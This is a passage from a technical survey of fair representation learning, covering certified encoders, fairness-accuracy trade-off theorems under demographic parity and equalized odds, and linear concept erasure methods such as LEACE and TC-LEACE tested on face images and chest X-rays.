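Later work has mostly confirmed the warning. *BLIND* (2022), which tries to reduce bias without using demographic labels, reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical for its tasks. It points to newer methods that leak less, including linear erasure, which blocks only linear auditors. Parikh and colleagues suspect that some earlier encoders improved fairness because they had failed to remove the attribute. Their own tests use five fresh auditors (a logistic regression, a boosted decision tree and three neural networks) trained on people whose data was not used to train the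 encoder. Even with the best removal method, an auditor's score for predicting sex on the Adult data fell only from 0.93 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The main change since 2018 is that careful studies no longer rely on the adversary's own score.

### Encoders that come with a certificate

Testing with more auditors can only raise the lower bound on how much a later classifier can discriminate. To give a regulator a guarantee, a data owner needs an upper bound that also covers auditors nobody has thought of.

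*Provably Fair Representations* proved in 2017 that no classifier's gap can exceed 2BA* − 1, where BA* is the balanced accuracy of the best possible auditor. That auditor guesses group 1 whenever P(A = 1 | Z) is at least P(A = 1), so the data owner must know these probabilities exactly to compute its score. The paper's experiments estimated them with a small neural network, and it left guarantees for finite samples to future work. The theorem holds, but in practice a data owner would report the score of an estimated auditor instead of the best one.

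*FARE* avoids this problem by restricting the encoder to a decision tree, which sorts people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. The tree favours splits that separate people with different outcomes while leaving the groups mixed. Because Z has so few possible values, we can work out the best auditor. If the groups are of equal size, it predicts the majority group in each cell, and its balanced accuracy is the majority's share of each cell, averaged over everyone.

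These shares still have to be estimated from a sample. The certificate allows for the error as follows:

1. Train the tree on one part of the data, and use the same part to estimate the sizes of the two groups.
2. On a second part, count the members of each group in every cell and calculate an upper confidence limit for the majority's share. The limits must all hold at once, so with more cells each one has to be more cautious.
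3. On a third part, average these limits over the people in the cells and add a margin for sampling error. The result, S, is an upper limit on the best auditor's balanced accuracy.
4. Report 2S − 1 as the certified gap.

In the experiments, the total chance of error across these steps was at most 5%. More data can make the certificate much tighter. If every cell held 50 people from each group, the observed majority share in each would be 50%, but the usual 95% interval would reach 60%, so the certificate would have to allow at least 20 points. With 5,000 people from each group in every cell, the interval would reach only 51%, and that minimum would fall to 2 points.

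A neural network trained on one *FARE* encoder's representation of the Heritage Health data predicted the outcome with 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points. The certificate was 39.1 points. To test it, the researchers trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half for accuracy and half to discriminate as much as possible, and all had gaps below 39.1 points. Some of those trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original network, so testing a single type of model would have been misleading.

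The certificate makes no assumption about the shape of the data or the vendor's model, whereas earlier ones assumed, for example, that the data followed a mixture of bell curves or that vendors used only one family of classifiers. It does assume that the people in the sample are drawn independently from the population on which the vendor will use the encoder, so it no longer holds if that population changes. The restriction to cells lowers the best achievable accuracy by up to 1.5 points. The certificates can be very loose. When the researchers reused the representations for new medical predictions, one encoder had a certificate of 73 points, although its measured gap was at most 20.

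Luo and colleagues let the data owner choose both the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the permitted chance of exceeding it, δ. Their method keeps a variational encoder, so Z need not consist of a few cells. It sets aside a tenth of the training data, uses the rest to train an encoder that looks likely to pass, and then trains an auditor on that encoder's output. It measures the auditor's gap on the reserved data and calculates an upper confidence limit. If the limit is at most ε, the method releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns no solution. It doesn't test a second encoder on the same reserved data, because after enough attempts one would pass by luck.

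With δ set at 10%, the method released an encoder in at least 90% of runs, and the gaps stayed within the chosen limits at least 90% of the time. Each setting had only 20 runs, so even if none failed, the true failure rate could be about 14%. The certificates from *FARE* were often several times larger than the requested gap, and predictions from its representations tended to be less accurate.

This second guarantee needs considerably stronger assumptions. Like *FARE*, it requires independent draws from an unchanged population. Its confidence limit comes from a t-test, which needs a sample large enough for the estimates to follow a bell curve. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the auditor is the best possible one. In practice the auditor is a neural network that might have missed something, and the confidence level does not account for a stronger auditor. Luo and colleagues acknowledge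 this limitation. They also tried limits based on mutual information, which need no auditor, but found them too loose to certify an encoder that was still useful. I therefore trust the method more than an ordinary audit but less than a certificate that covers every classifier.

### When leakage does no harm

All of this concerns what a vendor could do. Even if a representation clearly reveals the group, a particular model trained on it may not use that information.

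Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, studied image models that rely on shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In one experiment, they trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. One training set had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours, so a network could do well by recognising gender. A second training set was roughly balanced.

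The researchers then trained a linear auditor to predict gender from each network's internal features. Its AUC was almost the same for both, at 0.982 for the skewed network and 0.972 for the balanced one. Yet on a balanced test set, the skewed network's accuracy for its worst-served combination of gender and hair colour was much lower. Chest X-rays gave a similar result with the same type of network, with AUCs for sex of 0.924 and 0.909. With another type, the AUC on X-rays fell from 0.877 to 0.758 as the training data became balanced, so leakage and reliance sometimes move together. But nobody could have identified from the auditor's score alone which of the two hair-colour networks was using the shortcut.

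Parikh and colleagues give another reason why leakage does not always indicate misuse. A representation can contain only features relevant to the task and still reveal the group, if those features are more common in one group. In the earlier loan example, where Z reveals only who would repay, the best auditor scores 60%. It could get the same score from a clue to the group that is unrelated to repayment, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from the score.

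The right test therefore depends on whether the tester has access to the later model. Data owners who will never see the vendors' models have to plan for the most discriminatory one, so they need an upper bound on leakage. Someone examining one bank's model can directly compare its approvals and errors in the two groups, which is far better evidence of discrimination than an auditor's score.

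## What hiding the group costs when base rates differ

If an encoder leaks nothing about the protected attribute, every downstream classifier satisfies demographic parity. But if the groups' base rates differ, each of those classifiers must also make mistakes, no matter how much the bank knows about its applicants.

Take two groups of 100 loan applicants. In group 0, 60 are qualified, and in group 1, 30 are. The bank knows exactly who they are and has 90 loans to give. Left to itself, it would lend to the 90 qualified people and make no mistakes. Parity requires it to select 45 from each group instead, and this is the best it can do:

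| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 45 | 30 |
| Qualified, rejected | 15 | 0 |
| Unqualified, selected | 0 | 15 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 40 | 55 |

The bank rejects 15 qualified borrowers in group 0 and lends to 15 unqualified ones in group 1. Offering more or fewer loans wouldn't reduce the total number of mistakes. If the bank selects k people from each group, with k between 30 and 60, it rejects 60 − k qualified people in group 0 and selects k − 30 unqualified people in group 1, which always adds up to 30 mistakes. Any k outside that range produces more. The parity requirement alone causes these mistakes. Other mistakes arise when Z describes one group badly, which can happen even when base rates are equal.

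### A lower limit on the errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general result. Write p₀ and p₁ for the base rates, and Err₀ and Err₁ for the share of each group whose decision differs from their true outcome. For any classifier that satisfies demographic parity,

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The proof needs only the common selection rate, r.

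1. In group a, r − pₐ equals the share of people who are unqualified but selected, minus the share who are qualified but rejected. Errₐ is the sum of the same two shares, so Errₐ ≥ |r − pₐ|.
2. Going from p₀ to p₁ by way of r cannot be shorter than going directly, so |p₀ − r| + |r − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.
3. Applying step 1 to both groups gives the result.

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the base-rate gap or more, which is 15% in the example. The proof doesn't depend on the encoder or the classifier's inputs, so the same limit applies to a rule that uses A directly.

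The limit weights both groups equally, but overall accuracy weights them by size. Suppose group 1 makes up 5% of applicants and the bank selects 60% of each group. If the bank makes no mistakes in group 0 and is wrong about 30% of group 1, its overall error rate is only 1.5%.

If parity holds only approximately, the limit falls by the size of the demographic parity gap. No classifier's gap can exceed the total variation distance between the groups in Z, so

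Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − TV

With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 and a distance of 0.1, the two groups' error rates must still add up to at least 0.2. Earlier sections treated leakage as a defect, but it also makes an accurate classifier possible.

In the longer journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) construct a randomised classifier that reaches the limit, given the best possible classifier for each group. The limit has no simple formula for more than two groups, but a linear program can compute it. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Postprocessing* (2023) notes that their analysis assumes noiseless data, in which the features determine the outcome exactly. That paper also covers noisy data, giving the minimum error under parity as the solution of an optimal transport problem.

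### What parity cost on census data

Zhao and Gordon also measured how much hiding sex reduces accuracy on the Adult dataset. They trained the same neural network with and without an adversary trained to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer, and gave the adversary's loss increasing weight.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Err₀ + Err₁ | Difference between Err₀ and Err₁ | Demographic parity gap |
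|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

At a weight of 5, the parity gap had fallen by more than 80%, and the network made fewer than one additional mistake per 100 people. Raising the weight to 50 barely reduced the gap further but added 3.5 mistakes per 100.

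These results are consistent with the theorem but hardly test it. The theorem sets a minimum for total error, not for the error that parity adds. The base-rate gap between men and women is 0.197, and the ordinary network's two error rates already added up to 0.275, so the theorem didn't require any extra errors here. It matters most when a classifier would be very accurate without parity.

Zhao and Gordon pair this negative result with a positive one about accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups. They prove that

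|Err₀ − Err₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + TV + d

where nₐ is the error that even the best rule for group a would make, TV is the distance between the groups in the classifier's input, and d is how often the two groups' best rules disagree. A representation that hides the group removes the TV term. If the outcomes are also free of noise and the same rule is best for both groups, the error rates must be equal.

But those conditions cannot all hold when base rates differ. If Z had the same distribution in both groups and determined the outcome by the same rule, the groups would have the same base rate. More generally, once TV is zero, n₀ + n₁ + d is at least |p₀ − p₁|. So with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the guarantee always allows a difference of 0.3 in error rates. In the experiment, the difference stayed close to 0.11 throughout.

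### Splitting the difference between the groups

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive an identity that explains where the cost comes from. Choose any set of values of Z, such as those that lead the bank to approve a loan. In each group, the probability that Z falls in this set is an average over qualified and unqualified people, weighted by the base rate:

P(Z ∈ B | A = a) = pₐ P(Z ∈ B | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − pₐ) P(Z ∈ B | Y = 0, A = a)

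Subtracting group 1's equation from group 0's and rearranging gives

Δ = p₀Δ₁ + (1 − p₀)Δ₀ + (p₀ − p₁)ω

Here Δ is the overall difference between the groups, Δ₁ is the difference among qualified people, and Δ₀ is the difference among unqualified people, each taken as group 0 minus group 1. The last term contains the predictive signal, ω, which is the probability that Z falls in the set for a qualified member of group 1 minus the same probability for an unqualified member. Smola and Smola write the identity for whole distributions at once, using the same kernels as maximum mean discrepancy.

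In the loan example, let the set be the values that lead to approval.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | 45/100 − 45/100 | 0 |
| Δ₁ | 45/60 − 30/30 | −0.250 |
| Δ₀ | 0/40 − 15/70 | −0.214 |
| ω | 30/30 − 15/70 | 0.786 |

The right-hand side is 0.6 × (−0.250) + 0.4 × (−0.214) + 0.3 × 0.786 = −0.150 − 0.086 + 0.236 = 0, as it should be. The bank's decisions depend strongly on whether applicants are qualified, which on its own would favour group 0 by 23.6 percentage points. To cancel this, the bank has to treat equally qualified people differently, which violates equalized odds. The result is conditional leakage, because anyone who learns that a qualified applicant was rejected knows that the applicant belongs to group 0. Researchers have also measured conditional leakage in the embeddings of pretrained models.

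Now suppose a data owner wants Z to hide the group both overall and within each outcome, so that every classifier satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds together. Then Δ, Δ₁ and Δ₀ are zero for every possible set of values, which leaves

(p₀ − p₁)ω = 0

If the base rates differ, ω must be zero for every set. Z then has the same distribution among qualified and unqualified people, so it cannot help tell them apart.

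Barocas and colleagues had already proved this for a single score, and Smola and Smola extend it to representations. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for yes-or-no decisions. It uses a hypothetical bank with 6,000 experienced and 2,000 young mortgage applicants. Among the experienced applicants, 33% would repay on time, compared with 10% of the young ones. The bank's rule meets both statistical parity and equalized odds because, in each group, it selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. It is therefore no better than random selection at identifying who would repay.

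The difference in cost is large. In the 200-person example, parity alone forces at least 30 mistakes. Smola and Smola prove that a decision which satisfies equalized odds has an overall error rate of at least

min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − g / |p₀ − p₁|)

where p is the base rate of everyone together and g is the gap in selection rates. With p = 0.45 and g = 0, the minimum is 45%, or 90 mistakes, which the bank could achieve by rejecting everybody.

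The abstract of *The Pokémon Theorem* goes further than this proof, stating that features which remove group information also remove all predictive signal. That is true only if the features also remove group information within each outcome. A data owner who wants only demographic parity can keep a good deal of signal, as the table above shows.

### How much signal a little unfairness allows

The same identity also covers features that hide the group only partly. Let ε be the size of the overall difference between the groups, and ρ the larger of the differences within the two outcomes. Since p₀ and 1 − p₀ add up to 1, rearranging the identity gives

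signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p₀ − p₁|

in each group. For a yes-or-no decision, ε is the gap in selection rates. The signal is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (the share of unqualified people whom the bank selects), and ρ is the larger of the groups' gaps in those two rates. On a graph with unfairness, ε + ρ, along the bottom and signal up the side, the limit is a straight line from zero. It is steeper when the base rates are closer, so a given amount of unfairness then allows more signal.

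In the example, selecting 45 people from each group gives ε = 0 and ρ = 0.25, so the limit is 0.25/0.3 = 0.833. The signal is 0.75 in group 0 and 0.786 in group 1, both slightly below the limit. The perfect decision has a signal of 1 and an unfairness of 0.3, so it lies exactly on the line.

Smola and Smola reach other points on the line by starting from features that satisfy equalized odds and replacing them with a constant for a random share of people. Suppose the bank starts from the perfect decision but automatically rejects a random sixth of all applicants. On average it selects 50 people from group 0 and 25 from group 1, all of them qualified. The signal rises to 0.833 in both groups and mistakes fall from 30 to 15, while total unfairness stays at 0.25.

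This trade-off is efficient by their measure, but compared with the perfect decision, 15 qualified people lose a loan and nobody gains one. The bank could instead automatically approve the random sixth. That would reach the same point on the line without anyone losing a loan, but the bank would then lend to about 18 people who would not repay.

#### Three datasets

Smola and Smola compared real methods with this limit on Adult, the COMPAS reoffending data and 2018 Californian census data on incomes. For each dataset, they also calculated the best rule that sets a separate, partly random threshold for each group. The table gives the strongest signal such a rule can have while satisfying equalized odds exactly. The last column multiplies that signal by the base-rate gap to give the unavoidable difference in selection rates.

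| Dataset | Groups | Base-rate gap | Strongest signal | Required selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | men and women | 0.199 | 0.633 | 0.126 |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 0.132 | 0.306 | 0.040 |
| California | white and non-white respondents | 0.086 | 0.636 | 0.055 |

In every case, the strongest signal was the most that any threshold could achieve in the harder-to-predict group. Equalized odds therefore left predictions for that group as informative as before, but predictions for the other group had to become less informative to match. For people whose data was not used to fit the rules, unfairness was above the theoretical minimum by 9% on Adult, 0.5% in California and 87% on COMPAS. The COMPAS figure is too imprecise to show whether the rule missed that minimum.

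The trained encoders did much worse. Smola and Smola tested LFR, an adversarial encoder, and a variational encoder with an MMD penalty, each at a range of fairness weights, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting representations. Every decision fell below the line, as the algebra guarantees, and most fell well below it.

The logistic regression, with its fixed cut-off of one half, probably used the features poorly. Lost information does not seem to be the main reason. When Smola and Smola applied their group-specific thresholds to a score fitted to each encoder's features, they recovered between 93% and 98% of the original signal on Adult and nearly all of it on the other two datasets. But these figures come from each encoder's best setting and from rules that use the applicant's group, so they don't show that a group-blind vendor could do as well. They also don't show that the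 features hid the group.

### Matching the groups within each outcome

Since a useful representation cannot hide the group in both ways, one reply is to give up demographic parity. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, make the groups' distributions of Z match among people with the same outcome, and let them differ overall. Then Δ₁ and Δ₀ are zero, and the identity reduces to

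Δ = (p₀ − p₁)ω

Because |ω| cannot exceed 1, no classifier's selection gap can be larger than the base-rate gap. The lower limit on the errors also falls to zero. In the loan example, the bank can again approve all 60 qualified people in group 0 and all 30 in group 1.

Their encoder has two adversaries, one for each outcome, where LAFTR gives a single adversary Y as an input. They also train the predictor to minimise the sum of its false positive and false negative rates, instead of its overall error. This is meant to equalise accuracy, because under equalized odds

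|Err₀ − Err₁| = |p₀ − p₁| × |FPR − FNR|

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the bank rejects. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, a bank that wrongly selects 10% of unqualified people and wrongly rejects 30% of qualified people has error rates of 22% in group 0 and 16% in group 1. If both rates were 20%, its error rate would be 20% in each group.

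On Adult, every other method that Zhao and colleagues tested left a difference of about 12 points between the groups' error rates. At its strongest setting, their own method nearly eliminated the difference but made considerably more errors in total. They attribute the extra errors to the new prediction loss, which weights the two outcomes equally even though only a quarter of the people in the data have high incomes. On COMPAS, where 47% of defendants reoffended, their method increased errors less than the other fair encoders did.

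Equalized odds also lowers accuracy when outcomes are hard to predict, as the results for separate thresholds suggest. It still allows perfect decisions, but few lenders can make them. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, prove an upper limit on the accuracy of any classifier for a given permitted violation of equalized odds.

### Randomised representations

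A data owner who keeps demographic parity can at least avoid making its cost any higher. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, construct a representation on which the best classifier is as accurate as the best parity-satisfying classifier on the original data. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Within each group, rank people by their probability of being qualified.
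2. Mark every point in either ranking where the probability changes, measured as a share of the group.
3. Cut both rankings at all of these points. Where a cut falls among people with the same probability, divide them at random.
4. Release only the number of the slice that each person falls in.

In the example, the probability changes after the top 60% of group 0 and after the top 30% of group 1. The owner therefore makes three slices:

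| Slice | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 30 qualified | 30 qualified |
| Next 30% | 30 qualified | 30 unqualified |
| Bottom 40% | 40 unqualified | 40 unqualified |

Each slice contains the same number of people from both groups, so Z is independent of A. The best classifier approves the top slice and rejects the bottom one. Whatever it does with the middle slice, it makes 30 mistakes, which is Zhao and Gordon's minimum. Approving a random half of the middle slice gives the original 45 approvals from each group, on average.

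Randomness can also reduce errors when the bank knows less. In one of Agarwal and Deshpande's examples, scaled here to 80 people, the 40 members of group 0 all look identical, and 30 of them are qualified. In group 1, 20 people look like those in group 0, and half of these are qualified. The other 20 look different, and none of them is qualified. Without randomness, the bank can achieve parity only by accepting everybody or rejecting everybody, and either choice produces 40 mistakes. If it instead accepts the first 20 people in group 1 and a random half of group 0, it makes 30 mistakes on average.

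Their theorem means that hiding the group in this way loses no more accuracy than demographic parity does, though it does not reduce the loss from parity itself. The owner also needs each new applicant's group and everyone's exact probability of being qualified, and a real lender is unlikely to have either. Agarwal and Deshpande report no experiments, so it is unclear how much accuracy would remain when the owner has to estimate those probabilities.

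### When the recorded base rates may be wrong

All these losses depend on the recorded outcome. A defender of demographic parity can reply that the records are biased, so some of the lost accuracy is not a real loss.

Suppose 60 people in each group are qualified, but the records wrongly mark 30 of those in group 1 as unqualified. A bank that selects the 60 qualified people in each group makes no mistakes, but 30 of its choices will look like mistakes in the records.

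This is a good reason to distrust the measured loss, but parity doesn't tell the bank which people to choose. If the bank can't distinguish among the 70 people in group 1 whom the records mark as unqualified, it has to pick 30 of them at random. On average, only about 13 of those 30 will be qualified, so the bank lends to about 17 people who would not repay and still turns away about 17 who would. That is better for group 1 than following the records, which would exclude 30 qualified people, but it falls well short of correcting the bias.

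Biased records are a bigger problem for matching groups within each outcome. An encoder trained on these records would treat a bank that selects 60 people from group 0 and 30 from group 1 as perfectly fair, although the bank rejects half of the qualified people in group 1. Bargh and colleagues note that demographic parity doesn't need reliable outcome data, and that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it for this reason, but they recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on it.

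Past discrimination can also lower a group's base rate without making the records wrong. People who were denied good schools or jobs may be less able to repay a loan today. Parity then causes the lender real losses, and an applicant who defaults may end up worse off. One can still argue that the lender or the public should bear those losses, but that is a dispute about obligations, which better measurement won't settle.

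Wrong records and a real difference can produce identical data, so the bank cannot tell them apart by analysing only the features, groups and recorded outcomes. It would need new evidence, which it could get, for instance, by lending to a random sample of the people its records mark as unqualified and seeing how many repay.

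## Erasing a group from the embeddings of pretrained models

The encoders in earlier sections learn from the data owner's own dataset. For text and images, owners now usually start from a large pretrained model, such as the language model BERT or the image model CLIP. These models turn a sentence or picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers that can be used for many tasks. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that medical researchers increasingly share embeddings instead of scans to save storage and computing.

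Retraining a model of this size to hide each protected attribute would take a lot of computation, and someone who receives only the embeddings can't do it. Editing the model's output instead is much easier. The data owner fits a function called an eraser on embeddings of people whose group the owner knows, then applies it to every embedding before release. E stands for the original embedding and Z for the edited one.

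After Elazar and Goldberg showed how much information about the group adversaries miss, many researchers settled for hiding the group only from linear models, a narrower aim that they could guarantee to meet. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) describe this change in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*.

### When a linear model can do no better than guess

Linear erasure means changing a representation so that no linear model can predict A from it better than a constant guess. The paper *LEACE* (2023), named after the method it introduces, proves that this happens exactly when the groups have the same average:

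E[Z | A = 0] = E[Z | A = 1]

To see why equal averages are enough, take any linear model that predicts A from Z.

1. Its average prediction in each group is its prediction for the group's average Z, because the model is linear.
2. Squared error, logistic loss and other convex losses never increase on average when we replace each person's prediction with the average for their group.
3. If both groups have the same average Z, that replacement gives everyone the same prediction. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as the model.

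Conversely, if the averages differ, some small weight on Z lowers the logistic loss below that of the best constant guess. At that guess, where the weight is zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight is −Cov(Z, A), which is zero only if the averages are equal.

This guarantee covers average loss but not decisions made with a cut-off. A cut-off can still separate groups with equal averages, as in the earlier two-prototype example.

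### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the group averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by average squared distance, among all linear maps with an added constant. Let μ be the overall average embedding, Σ the covariance matrix of its numbers, and d the difference between the two group averages. For two groups, the formula is

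Z = E − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(E − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

The fraction measures how far the person lies along the direction that best separates the groups, and LEACE subtracts that fraction of d. Equivalently, LEACE rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the direction joining the group averages, and then undoes the rescaling.

Picture a scatter plot with only two numbers per person, x across and y up. Both have a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.5, so the cloud of points leans to the right. The groups are of equal size, with centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Since d is horizontal, LEACE can move people only left or right, and the formula reduces to

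Z = (y/2, y)

LEACE changes only x, moving each person onto the line x = y/2, and both group centres land at the origin. Setting everyone's x to zero would also make the group averages equal, but the average squared distance moved would be 4 instead of 3. LEACE moves people less because y/2 is the best linear prediction of x from y.

In this picture, LEACE removes one of two dimensions. In a real embedding with 768 numbers, it removes one of 768.

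### Keeping the task's signal with SPLINCE

LEACE ignores the outcome Y, so it may weaken the features that predict it. SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues first called SPLICE, adds the condition

Cov(Z, Y) = Cov(E, Y)

Suppose the outcome Y in the scatter plot has the same covariance with x as with y. SPLINCE then moves each point horizontally onto the line x = y, which gives Z = (y, y). It can do this unless the outcome's covariance points in the same direction as d.

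LEACE, SPLINCE and setting x to zero all leave the same information, namely y. A vendor who trains a new linear model therefore gets the same predictions from all three. Holstege and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the model is trained without a penalty on large weights. SPLINCE can help when the vendor uses such a penalty or keeps an existing model's final layer.

They tested the latter case on language models that complete sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" with "he" or "she". Each profession had one score for its stereotyped gender and another for its factual gender, which distinguishes "waiter" from "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6. Applying either LEACE or SPLINCE reduced this multiplier to about 0.8. The multiplier for the factual score started at 15.7, fell to 12.1 with LEACE, and rose to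 24.3 with SPLINCE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.0 to 7.7 with LEACE and to 13.4 with SPLINCE, so SPLINCE kept more of the factual information than LEACE but still changed how the model used it.

### Face images after erasure

In November 2026, He and colleagues published a test of what LEACE leaves behind. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people with yes-or-no labels for traits such as smiling or wearing earrings. They formed 85 pairs of traits. In each pair, one trait was the outcome Y and the other was the attribute A to be hidden. They took embeddings from four pretrained image models, fitted the eraser on some people's photographs, trained auditors on other people's, and tested the auditors on a third set.

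The measure is again AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability of ranking a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The ROC curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every cut-off. The table gives the range across the four image models, with each model's AUC averaged over the 85 pairs.

| Auditor predicting A | Photographs used for the test | AUC after LEACE |
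|---|---|---|
| Linear | those used to fit the eraser | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear | new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network | new people | 0.863–0.903 |

LEACE makes the groups' averages equal on the data used to fit it, so the first result is guaranteed, and an owner who reports only this figure has learned nothing about new people. The last result matters most to a vendor who wants to discriminate, because if an auditor's AUC is 0.863, some cut-off on its score selects the two groups at rates at least 47 percentage points apart.

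### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The second test, which is closer to a real release of data, used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The outcome was a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals that a patient has had invasive treatment. A pneumothorax appeared in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without a tube. The main embeddings came from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

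He and colleagues distinguish two ways to learn from an embedding whether a patient has the tube. The first is through the diagnosis, because patients with a pneumothorax are more likely to have a tube. The hospital has to accept this if it wants the embeddings to help with diagnosis. The second, which they want to prevent, is conditional leakage, the information the embedding adds about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis status.

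Guessing whether there is a tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of ½ + |p₀ − p₁|/2, where p₀ and p₁ are the base rates of the diagnosis without and with a tube. Here the AUC is 0.886.

LEACE passed both standard audits, but the erased embeddings still disclosed information about tube status that the diagnosis does not. A linear auditor scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the best auditor on new patients scored 0.804, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis status, however, an auditor recovered tube status with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

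The comparison with 0.886 did not reveal this because only about a fifth of the patient pairs in the overall AUC share the same diagnosis status. An auditor can rank those pairs well and still get a modest overall AUC if it ranks the other pairs badly.

Erasure also made diagnosis worse. A linear model's AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Much of the diagnostic information therefore remained, but in a form that linear models could not use.

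### Why equal averages create conditional leakage

The proof by He and colleagues explains both results for linear models. For any linear score computed from Z, let mₐ be the average score of people in group a with Y = 0, and mₐ + tₐ the average score of those with Y = 1.

1. The average score of the whole group is mₐ + pₐtₐ.
2. Linear erasure makes these averages equal, so m₀ + p₀t₀ = m₁ + p₁t₁.
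3. Suppose the score has no conditional leakage on average. Then m₀ = m₁, and t₀ and t₁ have the same value, t.
4. Step 2 becomes (p₀ − p₁)t = 0. If the base rates differ, t must be zero, and the score's average no longer distinguishes the outcomes.

A useful linear score must therefore treat the groups differently within at least one outcome. Suppose that, before erasure, a score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not they have a tube. The overall averages are then 0.88 with a tube and 0.11 without. If the score is to keep a difference of 1 between the diagnoses in both groups, erasure must lower it by 0.77 for patients with tubes relative to the others:

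| Average score after erasure | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |

Both columns now average 0.11, but within each row the score differs between X-rays with and without a tube. A treated pneumothorax (0.23) is also harder to distinguish from a chest with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube (0). The real scores followed this pattern. After LEACE, the linear model ranked an untreated pneumothorax above an X-ray with neither 81% of the time, down from 89% before erasure. For a treated pneumothorax, the figure fell from 95% to 61%.

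This is the linear counterpart of the base-rate identity in the previous section. It also applies to SPLINCE, which is designed to keep the linear signal for Y. If an eraser makes Z fully independent of A, the corresponding conflict arises for every kind of score.

The proof does not fully explain the 0.771. A linear auditor reached only 0.606 within diagnoses, and some of that came from estimating the eraser on a limited sample. Most of the leakage was nonlinear information, which LEACE's guarantee does not cover.

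### Erasing within each outcome

The proposed remedy, task-conditional LEACE or TC-LEACE, gives up equal averages for the whole population. Instead, it requires

Cov(Z, A | Y = y) = 0, for y = 0 and y = 1

so that the groups have equal averages among people with the same outcome. The owner measures the difference between the groups' averages separately for each outcome and removes both directions, using the same rescaling as LEACE. Fitting requires both A and Y, but the result is a single formula that the owner can apply to new patients without knowing either. It is the linear counterpart of equalized odds, just as LEACE is the linear counterpart of demographic parity.

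| AUC on the X-rays | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis status | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis status, linear auditor | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear model's loss, with almost the same conditional leakage as LEACE. Auditing all patients together would wrongly make it look leakier than LEACE, because such an audit also counts what the diagnosis itself reveals. But TC-LEACE did not protect patients' treatment history any better. One reason is that only 170 X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax, which left little data for estimating one of the eraser's two directions. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the same embeddings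 that they released, the linear auditor fell to about chance within each diagnosis, but the neural auditor still reached 0.655.

On the face images, TC-LEACE mainly helped with strongly related traits. In the most strongly related third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the loss from comparing people in different groups. In the most weakly related third, it was very slightly worse than LEACE. The planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An owner can estimate beforehand whether the change is worthwhile by using a formula based on the original embeddings. The formula closely predicted how much LEACE would reduce the performance of linear models on the faces, and somewhat overestimated the reduction on the X-rays.

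#### A cleaning method that increased leakage

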